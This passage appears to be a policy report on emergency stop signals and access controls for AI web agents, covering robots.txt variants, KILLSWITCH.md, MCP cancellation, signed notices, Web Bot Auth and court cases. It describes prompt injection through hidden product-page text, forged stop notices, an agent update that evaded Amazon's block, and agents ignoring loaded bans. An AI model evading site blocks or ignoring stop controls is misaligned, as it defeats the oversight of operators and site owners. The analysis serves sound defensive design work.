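The working group has struggled to agree on definitions. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that the group has made progress on training and mostly settled search, but still disputes a broader category covering what AI systems do with content outside training. Much of what agents do with web pages would fall into that category. A stop signal would also need agreed definitions, such as what counts as placing an order, and nobody could negotiate them during an emergency.

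### The shared training opt-out

Four companies have meanwhile backed a simpler signal that the working group has not adopted. On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced support for a draft by Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces its example:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
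Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The first line has the form of a crawler's name, but no crawler needs to use that name. The group records an objection to AI training on everything except the press kit, but it does not stop anyone from fetching a page. According to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*, an asterisk rule does not count as an objection under this scheme, so owners have to add the group themselves. Google will apply the group only where the file does not name Google-Extended.

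Microsoft will honour the signal from 1 February 2027, and Google intends to do so in early 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic have given no start date. Kelley's draft is an individual submission to the IETF, which anyone can make, and Cooper notes that the IETF receives more than 1,000 a year. The draft has no formal standing, but Cooper thinks the support of the four largest search and AI companies might make it a standard in practice. Its main advantage is that it keeps the existing grammar of robots.txt, so many crawlers already in use could read it.

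An emergency signal could use this method, with a reserved name that several operators agree to look for. They would have to agree well in advance, since Microsoft, the only one of the four to give a start date, set it three months after the announcement. They might also find an emergency stop harder to accept than a training opt-out, because a stop would interrupt a product that customers are using.

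Cloudflare has its own robots.txt line, Content-Signal. A site owner can write "no" in it to refuse a use of the content, such as search, but cannot use it to halt a program.

### Permission files for agents

*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* proposes a file called agent-permissions.json, in which a website lists the interactions it allows. Its rules can cover actions as well as addresses, so the site's owner could let an agent read an order form but not submit it.

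*terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) also lets a site set prices. In the sample file, search engines and agents may read articles for free, companies collecting training data pay $0.002 per request, and no one may use the premium section for training. The file can't enforce these terms, so Chowdhury pairs it with server software that checks signed requests and can refuse them or ask for payment. The prototype adds between 0.20 and 0.65 milliseconds to each request, a delay few sites would notice. But Chowdhury acknowledges that a signed statement of purpose proves who made it, not whether it is true, and that the server has no control over a page after sending it.

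Both files are still proposals, according to *Get In, Decide, Prove*. Cardillo (2026) has submitted an individual draft for another file, ai.txt. It would declare what a site allows, and a separate agents.txt would declare what agents can do there. With so many files, an agent may well check the wrong one. Keller and Thomson point out that software that does not recognise a method of stating preferences "will remain ignorant of that preference".

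### Stops within one operator's system

*KILLSWITCH.md* (2026) is a convention for a text file that developers place beside their own agent's code. The file sets limits at which the agent should slow down, pause or shut down. The sample file limits cost to $50, the error rate to 25% and failures in a row to five, and it forbids actions such as deleting a database or sending bulk email.

The convention is at least partly a marketing project. Its website calls it an "Open Standard" but names no standards body, quotes forecasts for the AI agent market but gives no user numbers for the convention, and offers the domain name for sale.

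The agent reads the file at startup, so a developer who edits it during a run may be too late. The file also comes with no software to enforce it, so unless the developer adds some, obedience depends on the language model. Yang and colleagues found that coding agents rarely refused a task even when they automatically loaded a ban on it. A developer who wants the $50 limit to hold has to enforce it in ordinary code.

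The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced to connect AI applications to tools and data, lets one program cancel work it has requested from another. Under the 2025 versions of its specification, the receiver of a cancellation notice SHOULD stop processing the request, but MAY ignore the notice if the work has finished or cannot be cancelled. The November 2025 version added an experimental feature for longer tasks. When a program cancels one of these, the receiver MUST mark the task as cancelled but only SHOULD try to stop the work, so a task can keep running after it has been marked as cancelled.

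Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol to let agents hand tasks to each other. Its 2025 specification is no stricter, since the server will attempt to cancel a task but "success is not guaranteed". Both protocols allow for failed cancellations because a program cannot, for example, recall an email it has already sent.

These messages raise few questions about authority, because the program that requested the work is also the one that cancels it. For the same reason, they are useless as a general alarm. A shop receiving unwanted orders did not request them, so it has no request to cancel.

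### A stop that crosses operators

At least one IETF draft, *The Covenant* (Howlett, 2026), describes a stop that could cover many companies. It proposes that every participating agent carry a signed badge and have a place in a hierarchy, with governments at the top, organisations below them and individual agents at the bottom. Whoever governs a branch may stop any agent on it, so a company could stop its whole fleet, and a regulator could stop every agent registered in its jurisdiction.

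The issuer chooses one of three levels. "Suspend" pauses an agent and saves its state so it can resume. "Terminate" ends the session, and the system rolls back unfinished transactions or flags them as interrupted. "Halt" stops everything without an orderly shutdown and prevents new agents from starting in the affected branch until someone with enough authority signs a command to resume.

Participation is voluntary, but agents without a valid badge would lose access to services that require one. An agent that had never joined and ran on a private computer would not receive the stop signal.

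The hierarchy also gives no authority to the victims. Suppose a dozen companies have registered their shopping agents across three countries, and the agents begin placing unwanted orders. In Howlett's example hierarchy, only a government has authority over several unrelated companies, so three governments would have to act. The shops would probably notice the problem first, but they could not stop any of the agents.

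| Format | Who writes it | Who reads it | Must the reader obey? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Preferences | Website owners | Companies that collect web content | No | IETF working-group drafts |
| Shared training opt-out | Website owners | Four companies so far | No, but all four have promised to | Individual draft, due to start in 2027 |
| agent-permissions.json | Website owners | Agents | No | Research proposal |
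| terms.txt | Website owners | Crawlers and agents | No, but the paired server software can refuse them | One researcher's proposal, with a prototype |
| KILLSWITCH.md | Developers | Their own agents | Only if the developer enforces it | Marketing-led convention |
| MCP and Agent2Agent cancel messages | The program that requested the work | The program doing the work | It should stop, or will try to | Published protocols |
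| The Covenant | Whoever governs a branch | Control systems of registered agents | Yes, once the operator has joined | Individual draft, expires 10 December 2026 |

Howlett's draft, an individual submission by an independent author, is the only format in the table that amounts to an emergency stop across operators. The published cancel messages can stop work, but each reaches only one receiver. The formats that address many companies at once only express standing preferences.

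### Why the stop has to be signed

As Lee and colleagues point out, a stop text in a web page uses the same channel as prompt injection, the technique of hijacking agents with planted instructions. An agent that resists such attacks well will probably ignore a genuine stop too. But if an agent obeys every stop it reads, anyone who can post a product review can halt it, including a seller who wants to keep agents from buying a competitor's goods.

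The preference formats do not solve this problem. Keller and Thomson warn that unless a method identifies the source of a preference, its recipient can assume nothing about the source. A line in robots.txt implies only that it came from the server. If preferences conflict, their default rule is to follow the most restrictive one. That is reasonable for AI training, where a company loses some data if it obeys a forged refusal. For an emergency stop, the same rule would let anyone who could publish a notice halt every agent that read it.

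A digital signature would show who issued the stop. The issuer computes the signature from the message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. The stop would therefore be verifiable. *Defining Machine Readability for Usage Preferences and Policy Expression* (Vaughan, 2026) lists verifiability as one of five properties a policy must have before software can reliably act on it.

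Ordinary code outside the language model should check the signature and pause the agent. The model then never has to decide whether a command is genuine, and developers can keep training it to distrust instructions in web pages. Howlett similarly allows agents to observe the results of a stop command but not to act within the system that handles it.

### What a trustworthy notice would contain

The following notice is an illustration and does not come from any existing standard. A fictional incident desk issues it after hidden text in product pages causes agents to place unwanted orders.

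```
number:    41
issuer:    incident-desk.example
scope:     all agents; action = place_order
reason:    hidden text in product pages triggers orders
issued:    2027-03-08 14:05 UTC
expires:   2027-03-08 18:05 UTC
lift:      signed notice from the same issuer, naming 41
signature: (computed from all the lines above)
```

An operator's software checks for notices every five minutes and finds this one at 14:08. It tests the signature against a public key that the operator installed beforehand, since an attacker could forge a notice and enclose a matching key. It then confirms that the notice has not expired and that its number is higher than that of the last notice it accepted. Once the notice passes these checks, the software blocks any order the agent tries to place, but the agent can still compare prices or book a doctor's appointment.

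Howlett's scope field names a branch of the hierarchy, such as a company or one agent. It identifies whose agents must stop but not which of their activities. A regulator who wanted to stop unwanted purchases would therefore also halt the agents booking appointments, unless their operators had registered them on separate branches. A signal that named an action would be more precise, but operators would have to use the same names for actions. Such a signal would also be hard to apply to an agent that clicks through a shop in an ordinary browser, because the agent may have no separate ordering function for the code to block.

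A stop signal should include a **reason**, so that operators can judge whether the stop makes sense and explain it to their customers. The software should show the reason to people but never pass it to the model as an instruction. Otherwise, someone who stole a key could tell agents what to do as well as stop them.

**Time and number.** Without a time and a number on each notice, someone could save a genuine one and resend it a year later, and its signature would still be valid. Chowdhury prevents a similar trick in terms.txt by limiting signed requests to five minutes and accepting each one only once. An attacker could also hide a new stop by serving a copy of the page from before the emergency. To guard against this, the issuer could sign a fresh "no stop in force" message every few minutes. Software that received only an old message could then detect a problem, but its operator would still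 have to decide in advance whether it should halt.

**Expiry.** Howlett's sample command has an expiry field but leaves it empty, so the stop lasts until someone lifts it. In the illustration, the desk must issue a new notice after four hours if the attack continues. The agents would resume too early if the desk went offline during the attack, but a mistaken stop would idle them for at most four hours, even if the desk then lost its key.

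**Lifting the stop.** Howlett allows only the issuer or a higher authority to resume suspended or halted agents. This prevents an attacker from restarting them, but if the holder of the top key lost or abused it, the agents might remain halted because no higher authority could resume them. Howlett allows for parallel hierarchies that could overrule one another, but leaves their design to others.

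### Who could hold the key

An operator can hold a key that stops its own agents, and a website owner can hold one that stops agents on its site. Both have an obvious claim to this authority and could do little damage elsewhere, but neither key works beyond its holder's own agents or site.

A government can claim legal authority over many operators at once. Howlett lets each jurisdiction decide who holds its top key, which would last five to ten years. An official could use that key to stop fraudulent orders, but also to stop agents that gather news. A large AI company might respond faster than a government, but the company could also shut down its competitors' products, so they would have good reason not to install its key.

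Several organisations could instead share the power to sign, for example with any three out of five able to issue a stop together. If each has a 2% chance of having its key stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that thieves obtain at least three keys is about 1 in 13,000, compared with 1 in 50 for a single key. The arrangement could also be more dependable in an emergency. If each organisation independently responds within ten minutes 90% of the time, at least three will do so 99% of the time, but all five only 59% of the time.

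These numbers are invented, and real failures are rarely independent. The five organisations might use the same security software or come under pressure from the same government.

The more reliably agents obey a signal, the more an attacker gains by forging it. If a million agents each complete three tasks an hour, a forged stop lasting four hours delays 12 million tasks. A pause might do little more than delay work, but Howlett's "Halt" allows no orderly shutdown, so it could leave agents partway through payments or database changes.

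Honest issuers will raise false alarms as well. Let p be the probability that an emergency is real, H the harm that a stop would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the work it interrupts. On these terms a stop is worthwhile when

pH > C.

If H is 20 times C, the issuer should act whenever the chance of a real emergency is above 5%. But about 19 in 20 alarms issued near that threshold would be false, and many operators would disconnect the signal before a real emergency came.

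A narrow stop interrupts less work, so operators could tolerate more false alarms. An issuing body might require one signature to pause a single kind of action for an hour, and three to halt every agent. Howlett's draft instead lets any issuer use any of the three levels on any agents it governs, but requires the issuer to record the evidence for the stop in a signed log.

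## Blocking, signed identity and withdrawal of access

A signature can prove who issued a stop notice, but software can still ignore the notice. Other parties can help enforce it by refusing the agent something it needs, such as a web page, a payment or the use of a language model. The weakest of these measures block only software that a server recognises, while the strongest block every agent that lacks a valid permission.

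### Blocking by name, address and behaviour

A server can check each request before answering it and refuse any client that calls itself GPTBot. It can also refuse a client that uses a trusted bot's name but connects from an address that the bot's operator hasn't published. Bot-detection services also look at behaviour, such as how fast a visitor requests pages. Many sites leave this work to a content delivery network, a company such as Cloudflare whose servers stand between a site and its visitors.

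A server can refuse access without the software's agreement, but it has to recognise the software first. *Get In, Decide, Prove* measured how often merchants' sites block software that identifies itself honestly. The researchers sent two such clients, a simple bot and an automated browser, to 555 sites. Neither could read the home page at 105 of them (18.9%), and the share rose to 29% for retail sites and 43% for the 35 travel sites. Wang and colleagues tested seven browsing agents, and six got past Cloudflare's free controls. The two studies used different sites, but blocking seems to be most effective against software that openly identifies itself.

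Some software also gains access to sites under a false name. DataDome, which sells bot detection, reports in *Agentic threats and industry trends defining 2026 so far* (2026) that 79.7% of roughly 700,000 sites admitted a client with a false ChatGPT-style name. Some of those sites presumably admit everyone, so the figure doesn't show how many the name fooled. Impostors make up a small share of the traffic under well-known names. DataDome's *AI traffic report* counts 7.9 million false ChatGPT-User requests, but even for PerplexityBot, which had the highest rate of impersonation, only about 2.4% of requests were fraudulent.

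### Scrapers for hire

An AI company that a site has blocked can pay a scraping vendor to fetch the pages. TollBit's *The Data Acquisition Stack Scraping Your Site* (2026) draws on an analysis of nearly 40 such vendors. Some route requests through home internet connections so that they look like ordinary visitors. Others copy a site's text from Google's results pages and never contact the site. Advanced services charge up to $22.50 per 1,000 pages.

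TollBit, which sells bot controls, bought top-tier subscriptions to several scrapers and ran them against its own server and 30 publishers' sites. On its own server, none requested robots.txt before fetching the page, and all posed as current versions of Chrome. One used at least ten network addresses within a second. On the publishers' sites, some scrapers retrieved the full text of paywalled articles.

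The scrapers failed completely in three cases, which TollBit attributes to paywalls that ran on the publisher's server. With a server-side paywall, the server sends the article only to readers who have shown proof of a subscription, so a scraper without that proof never receives the text. The scrapers consistently got past paywalls that ran in the visitor's browser, where a script hides text that the server has already sent. A scraper can ignore that script, much as it can ignore robots.txt.

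### Puzzles and traps

A site that can't tell people from software can make every visit require more computation. With a proof-of-work gate, such as the free program Anubis, the server sends the browser a random string. The browser combines the string with one number after another and computes a hash (a scrambled code of fixed length) each time, until it finds a hash that starts with enough zeros. It then sends back the number that worked, which the server can check with a single computation.

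If the hash has to start with five zeros in base 16, the browser needs about a million attempts on average (16⁵ = 1,048,576). A laptop making a million attempts a second would take about one second, and an old phone making 100,000 would take about ten. At the laptop's speed, a scraper that solved the puzzle for each of a million pages would need 291 hours of computing, or about $15 at five cents an hour. The same pages would cost $22,500 to scrape at TollBit's top price, so the puzzle adds less than a thousandth to that cost. A sixth zero would raise the scraper's computing cost to about $230, but the phone's owner would wait nearly three minutes.

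Puzzles keep out simple crawlers that don't run scripts, at least until their operators add a solver. Puzzles also keep out people who turn scripts off for security. A browsing agent uses a real browser, which solves the puzzle automatically, and a second's delay makes little difference to an agent placing a $50 order. *Get In, Decide, Prove* cites research in which challenges did not reliably stop such agents.

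A crawler trap is a maze of generated pages behind links that human visitors can't see. Crawlers that follow every link get stuck requesting useless pages, and the site's owner can tell from those requests which visitors are crawlers. The owner can list the maze in robots.txt so that crawlers that obey the file stay out. But the site has to generate and serve the pages, and a person using a text browser or a screen reader may come across a badly hidden link. Traps are of little use against shopping agents, which have no reason to explore a whole site.

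### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth is a protocol that lets software prove which operator sent it. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current draft. Suppose an operator at agents.example sends a shopping agent to shop.example:

1. **Publishing a key.** The operator creates a pair of keys and puts the public one in a file at a reserved address on agents.example.
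2. **Signing the request.** The agent's software adds three headers to each request. One contains the signature, one lists what the signature covers and when it expires, and one gives the address of the key file. The signature normally covers the name of the shop's domain, so nobody can reuse it at a different shop.
3. **Verification.** The shop, or the network that protects it, fetches the key file and checks the signature. It keeps a copy of the file for later requests.
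4. **Admission or refusal.** The shop applies its own rule for agents.example, which may be to admit the agent, limit its requests or refuse it. If a request has no signature, the shop can refuse it and ask for one.

The protocol improves on addresses and user-agent strings because an impostor can't produce the signature without the private key. But a valid signature doesn't show "whether the Agent is benign", as Meunier and Major note. Reyzelman (2026) makes the same point in *Intent, Not Identity*, comparing the protocol to knowing who is at the door without knowing whether to open it.

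A signature that covers only the domain name is valid for any page or action on that site until it expires. Someone who captured it from a request to read a page could attach it to a request to place an order. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), the draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about a minute.

The draft has no way to revoke a key. An operator whose key has been stolen can delete it from the file, but a site will accept the key until its stored copy of the file expires. The draft's sample file lets sites store it for 24 hours, so a stolen key could still work for a day after it is deleted, as an old robots.txt rule can. An operator also can't stop its agents by taking the key file offline, because a site that fails to fetch the file must not discard its stored copy. This is the opposite of the robots.txt rule for server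 errors.

A shop that wants to refuse the agent can still change its own rule for agents.example and apply it to the next request.

### Who signs

Adoption of signed requests was still at an early stage in 2026. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documented 30 agents, and only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Six used user-agent names resembling Chrome's and connected from home or local IP addresses.

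Other large companies have since begun signing requests. Amazon's AgentCore service signs its browser traffic, and Google signs a subset of Google-Agent's requests, according to Rijo. Google calls this experimental and advises sites to keep checking addresses as their main method. In *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (2026), Rijo reports that Jérôme Segura of DataDome saw Meta begin signing some requests around 12 October, though still relatively few.

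The standard is also behind schedule. The IETF working group's charter, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, set a target of April 2026 for submitting a specification for approval, but the group did not adopt the protocol as a working draft until 1 September. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that identifying AI agents was a recurring theme at the IETF's next meeting. Because the standard is unfinished, a shop that required signatures today would turn away many legitimate agents.

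### Withdrawing permission

Websites normally admit any visitor they haven't blocked. An agent blocked by an online shop can therefore return under a new name. Web Bot Auth doesn't prevent this, because the agent's operator can publish its keys at a new address. If the shop instead refuses every agent that lacks its permission, changing names doesn't help the agent get in. The shop can then stop an agent it has admitted by withdrawing permission, which works even if the agent doesn't read, understand or agree to a notice.

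In *Know Your Agent*, Loosemore (2026) describes checks that a public service or business could run before each consequential action by an agent. The service first checks who sent the agent, then whether the person it acts for has allowed this exact action and has not cancelled the permission. Finally, it applies its own limits, such as a spending cap or asking the person to confirm again. A cancellation recorded at 14:05 would stop an order at 14:06, even if the agent had been running since the morning.

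Withdrawing permissions could also stop agents at many sites at once. Suppose every shop accepted permissions from one issuer, and each permission lasted ten minutes. If the issuer stopped renewing them, every agent that depended on them would lose access within ten minutes, even at shops that had not heard of the emergency. A failure at the issuer would have the same effect.

Withdrawing a permission can also stop agents that are behaving properly. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that anyone can copy an agent's software or its key, and that the copies are cryptographically indistinguishable. Withdrawing the key stops all of them, so a site can't use it to stop only the copy that is misbehaving.

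Similarly, when millions of people use the same commercial agent, a site that blocks its operator blocks all of them. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes how such services hide the individual user from the server. In *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026), Rijo reports that a "Hashed User ID" now lets sites act on one account behind a shared agent. This would help against one abusive customer, but if the agents were following planted instructions, the harmful orders would come from many innocent accounts.

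The greatest weakness is that sites don't ask people for permission, so an agent that operates its user's own browser can look like that user and enter without it. To close this gap, a site would have to demand some proof from every visitor. Cloudflare expects some sites to require an account, according to PC Gamer's *Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot*.

Loosemore's limits on actions don't require identifying the visitor. A shop that learns of unwanted orders could ask for confirmation by text message before it accepts any order, whether a person or an agent placed it. This would delay human customers by a few seconds and stop any agent that couldn't read the messages.

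### Cloudflare's default rules for agents

Cloudflare introduced default blocking of AI agents in 2026, though only on some pages. Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, announced on 1 July that the company would sort AI traffic into three main categories:

| Category | What the software does | Default for new domains from 15 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Builds an index to answer later questions | Allowed |
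| Agent | Acts for a person, usually in real time | Blocked on pages with advertisements |
| Training | Collects content to train a model | Blocked on pages with advertisements |

The agent category includes fetchers such as ChatGPT-User and models that operate a browser. Site owners can change each setting, even on free accounts. Cloudflare used to admit every bot it had verified, but it now admits a verified bot only if the site allows its category. It still blocks unverified bots by default.

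Cloudflare designed these rules to protect advertising revenue, and they would do little in the shopping emergency. Checkout pages rarely carry advertisements, so the default would leave most of them open to agents. The default also applies only to agents that Cloudflare recognises.

The power to withdraw verification matters more for an emergency stop. Lee and Becker write that bots will lose their verified status and their access if they abuse site owners' stated limits on reusing content. They call this "a deterrent with teeth", since more than 20% of web domains use Cloudflare. If Cloudflare withdrew an agent's status during an emergency, it could shut the agent out of many of those sites without asking the operator or each site's owner, but the agent could continue on the rest of the web.

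Cloudflare also has a feature that rewrites a site's robots.txt to match the owner's settings in Cloudflare's control panel, according to Rijo's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (2026). Crawlers that obey robots.txt can then read the same preference that Cloudflare enforces by blocking crawlers that don't.

### Cutting off the model, the host or the payment

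Most of an agent's suppliers can stop it more completely than a website can. An agent that uses a hosted model sends the provider a request before each step, because the model's output determines what the agent does next. Each request includes a key that identifies the customer. If the provider cancels the key, the agent gets no further instructions and halts at its next step, whichever site it is on. A cloud company can also shut down the computer or rented browser an agent runs in.

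The provider first has to work out which key to cancel. A shop that receives unwanted orders can't see the agent's requests to the model, and the provider, which can see them, may not know that the orders are unwanted. A single key may serve a company with thousands of customers, most of whose agents are doing nothing wrong. Cutting off an agent between two steps may leave a customer who has paid for a flight without a hotel booking. A developer with accounts at two providers can switch to the other, so the providers would have to act together.

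Payment services can stop an agent from spending money but not from posting messages or copying data. According to Rijo, Cloudflare, Visa and Mastercard built agent payment systems in October 2025 on the same foundation as Web Bot Auth. A card network that recognised a payment as an agent's could decline it without blocking the customer's own purchases. But if the agent types the card number into an ordinary checkout form, the network can't easily distinguish the agent's payment from the customer's.

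An agent can avoid some of these controls by running an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on a private computer:

| Who acts | Agent using a hosted model | Agent with an open-weight model on a private computer |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Stops at its next step | No effect |
| Cloud host | Stops if it runs on the host's machines | No effect |
| Payment service | Can't spend through that service | Can't spend through that service |
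| Website or its network | Loses access if recognised | Loses access if recognised |

The private agent still needs websites, and a payment service to buy anything, but it may be hard for them to recognise. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* notes that Browser Use, an open-source agent, advertises that it can bypass anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". Open-weight models often run on rented computers, where the host can still shut them down.

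### The gatekeeper objection

If websites refused every agent without an approved credential, the companies that approve credentials would gain power over who may use the web. EFF, a digital-rights organisation, warns that Web Bot Auth would let sites block "competitors, dissidents, or anyone who hasn’t paid". Journalists use automated access to investigate discrimination, researchers to find security flaws, and the Internet Archive to preserve old pages. A large AI company can pay for access to thousands of sites, but an archive or a startup may not be able to. Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare's troubling shift from guardian to gatekeeper* adds that small websites might disappear from AI training data because they lack the bargaining power to license their content.

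Much of the criticism concerns Cloudflare's size. The blog post *Cloudflare is on the offensive against AI bots* (2025) accepts the company's reasons for blocking crawlers but argues that blocking should be off unless site owners turn it on. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* argues that new or niche agents start at a disadvantage if one network's registry decides which agents are good. Bright Data's *One Gatekeeper Is Too Many* says Cloudflare is trying to become a toll booth for public information, though Bright Data sells scraping services and would lose business if the blocks worked.

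Cloudflare's treatment of the largest crawlers gives the objection some support. Under its July plan, sites that blocked training would also have blocked Googlebot, Applebot and BingBot, which collect pages for both search and training. Southern's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (2026) reports that by 15 September Cloudflare had introduced a setting that lets sites refuse training while keeping these crawlers for search. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) presents this as a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Site owners no longer have to choose between search visitors and control over training. But few sites can do without Google's search traffic, which gives Google leverage that a new crawler lacks.

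Defenders can reply that Web Bot Auth itself has no gatekeeper. Anyone with a domain can publish a key, and any site can check a signature without asking a third party. Meunier and Major write that the protocol gives sites no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently. Under its charter, the IETF group will not work on reputation scores, and it is to avoid bottlenecks and address the effects on the openness of the web. Cloudflare has also proposed a format that anyone can use to publish a list of signing agents. A library association, for example, could use it to vouch for archives.

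These safeguards apply to the protocol, but the critics mainly worry about how companies will use it. Most sites that check signatures do so through an intermediary, and Cloudflare requires operators to register their key files before it treats their traffic as verified. A site owner who never opens the settings will follow Cloudflare's list, even if others exist.

The web is also already less open to small operators than the objection implies. The declared test clients in *Get In, Decide, Prove* could not read almost a fifth of merchants' home pages, and an unknown operator has few ways to prove it is honest. Buying a dedicated block of network addresses is expensive, as Meunier and Major point out, while publishing a key costs very little. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a benefit of a two-tier web, where identified agents get more access than anonymous ones. Small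 operators would gain from this only if sites accepted their signatures.

IETF's draft *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026) proposes a way to admit bots without identifying them. A bot could prove that it meets certain criteria, and a site could limit how many requests the bot makes without being able to link those requests to one another. This would protect a researcher investigating a company that might otherwise block the research. But sites couldn't keep lists of allowed or refused bots, so they couldn't withdraw one operator's access in an emergency.

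Sites would avoid much of this conflict if they left reading open and required a revocable permission only for actions such as payments and orders. Archives, journalists and most researchers only need to read public pages, while the most urgent emergencies involve those actions. A startup with a shopping agent would still have to persuade shops or their networks to admit it.

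## What the law adds to a signal

Websites and suppliers can cut off only the agents they recognise. A legal duty could also apply to operators whose agents got past them, and could give operators a reason to obey a signal that nothing else enforces. US courts have so far given robots.txt little legal force. European copyright law attaches legal consequences to a machine-readable refusal, and California law does the same for a privacy signal that browsers send.

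### Four claims under US law

No US federal statute requires software to obey robots.txt, so a website owner has to fit the refusal into a law written for something else:

| Claim | What the website has to show |
|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The defendant agreed to the site's terms and broke them |
| Unauthorised access, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) | The defendant intentionally accessed a computer without permission, or beyond it, and caused at least $5,000 in damage |
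| Circumvention, under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) | The defendant got around a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work |
| Trespass to chattels | The defendant interfered with someone else's property, such as a server, and harmed it |

Few judges have had to decide how robots.txt fits into any of these. Goldman searched a database of US cases for *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* and found only 17 that mentioned the file or its equivalents. Goldman concludes that nobody yet knows whether robots must check the file or honour it.

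eBay won one of the earliest of these cases. In 2000 a federal court in California ordered Bidder's Edge to stop sending robots through the auction site, on the theory that they were trespassing on eBay's servers. Three years later the California Supreme Court narrowed that theory in *Intel v. Hamidi*, ruling that unwanted emails are not a trespass if they neither damage a computer system nor impair it. Agents that place unwanted orders would have the same defence, because a large shop's servers can process the orders without difficulty. The harm falls on the customers and the shop's business.

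### Robots.txt as a sign on a lawn

The clearest ruling on robots.txt came from a lawsuit by Ziff Davis, which publishes Mashable, CNET and IGN. Ziff Davis alleged that OpenAI's GPTBot had scraped its sites despite a ban in robots.txt, and that this was circumvention under the DMCA. Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed the claim on 15 December 2025, comparing the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not control access to a lawn.

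The decision rests on the statute's definition of a measure that controls access. Such a measure, in its ordinary operation, requires visitors to supply information or go through some process, with the copyright owner's authority, to get in. A password meets this definition, but robots.txt doesn't require visitors to do anything, and a crawler that never requests the file still gets the page.

Ziff Davis then tried to add allegations that OpenAI had encouraged site owners to rely on robots.txt, that employees later found compliance was hindering their work, and that the company reconfigured GPTBot to bypass the file. Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, assumed for the sake of argument that this was true and still refused the amendment. The file has an effect only if the bot's maker chooses to build a bot that heeds it, so it does not become a barrier even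 if the maker deliberately stops heeding it. No court has tested the allegations, and GPTBot obeyed the full ban at Duke in early 2025.

The ruling rejected one claim but let others proceed, including contributory infringement and the removal of copyright information, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim* (2025). OpenAI was still contesting the contributory infringement claim in June 2026. The decision does not bind other courts and concerns only section 1201. Goldman nevertheless expects scrapers to cite it in trespass and computer-access cases, where the Supreme Court has suggested that a website's technological "gates" may matter.

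A barrier that tests visitors has a better chance of legal protection. Google protects its search results with SearchGuard, which, according to internetcases, uses script challenges and CAPTCHAs to tell people from automated systems. Reddit sued the scraping company SerpApi and its customer Perplexity for getting around SearchGuard to collect Reddit content. In July 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer let the main circumvention claims proceed. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the judge treated SearchGuard as an access control because it blocks access to content, even though it doesn't control how the content is used afterwards.

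That same month, a federal judge in California dismissed Google's own case against SerpApi over the same barrier. Search Engine Journal's *Court Dismisses Google’s DMCA Claims Against SerpApi* explains that the claims failed because the DMCA does not protect a barrier that blocks scrapers from results containing no copyrighted material. The judge gave Google 21 days to amend a narrow part of the case about copyrighted images.

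The legal distinction therefore follows the technical one fairly closely. Section 1201 doesn't protect a text file that only contains instructions to stay away, but it may protect a system that blocks software, provided the system guards copyrighted works. This protection is of little use in an emergency. For example, an agent that makes purchases its user didn't want has not copied anything that would justify a lawsuit.

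### An agent that a shop had told to stay out

*Amazon v. Perplexity* is closer to the emergency case because it involves an agent that acts inside a shop. Perplexity's Comet is a browser with an AI assistant that can search for and buy products. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use Amazon's store, and Perplexity declined to give the assistant a user-agent string that would let Amazon recognise it. According to IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, Amazon then blocked Comet's digital fingerprint, Perplexity released an update that evaded the block, and Amazon sent a cease-and-desist letter. Amazon sued in November 2025. Cloudflare had accused Perplexity of similar behaviour three months earlier.

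Amazon had made its refusal clear in words, in code and through lawyers. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found that Amazon was likely to win under the CFAA and its California equivalent, and issued a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies until the case is decided. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision against a company that had kept using Facebook after a cease-and-desist letter. On this reasoning, a customer's permission to use an account did not count as Amazon's permission. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that the order barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and told Perplexity to destroy the data they had collected.

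The order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold about a week later and vacated it on 4 August. The appeal turned on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out how the court traced each step:

1. The browser on the user's own computer requests a page from Amazon.
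2. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers reply with the next instruction, such as which button to click.
4. The browser carries out the instruction and contacts Amazon again.

Perplexity's servers never exchange data with Amazon's, so the court concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help. It ruled out the assistant because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and the assistant is a tool "however advanced". The judges also noted that the CFAA is a criminal law, so they should resolve doubts against liability. Amazon's reading might have made people criminals merely for using the browser.

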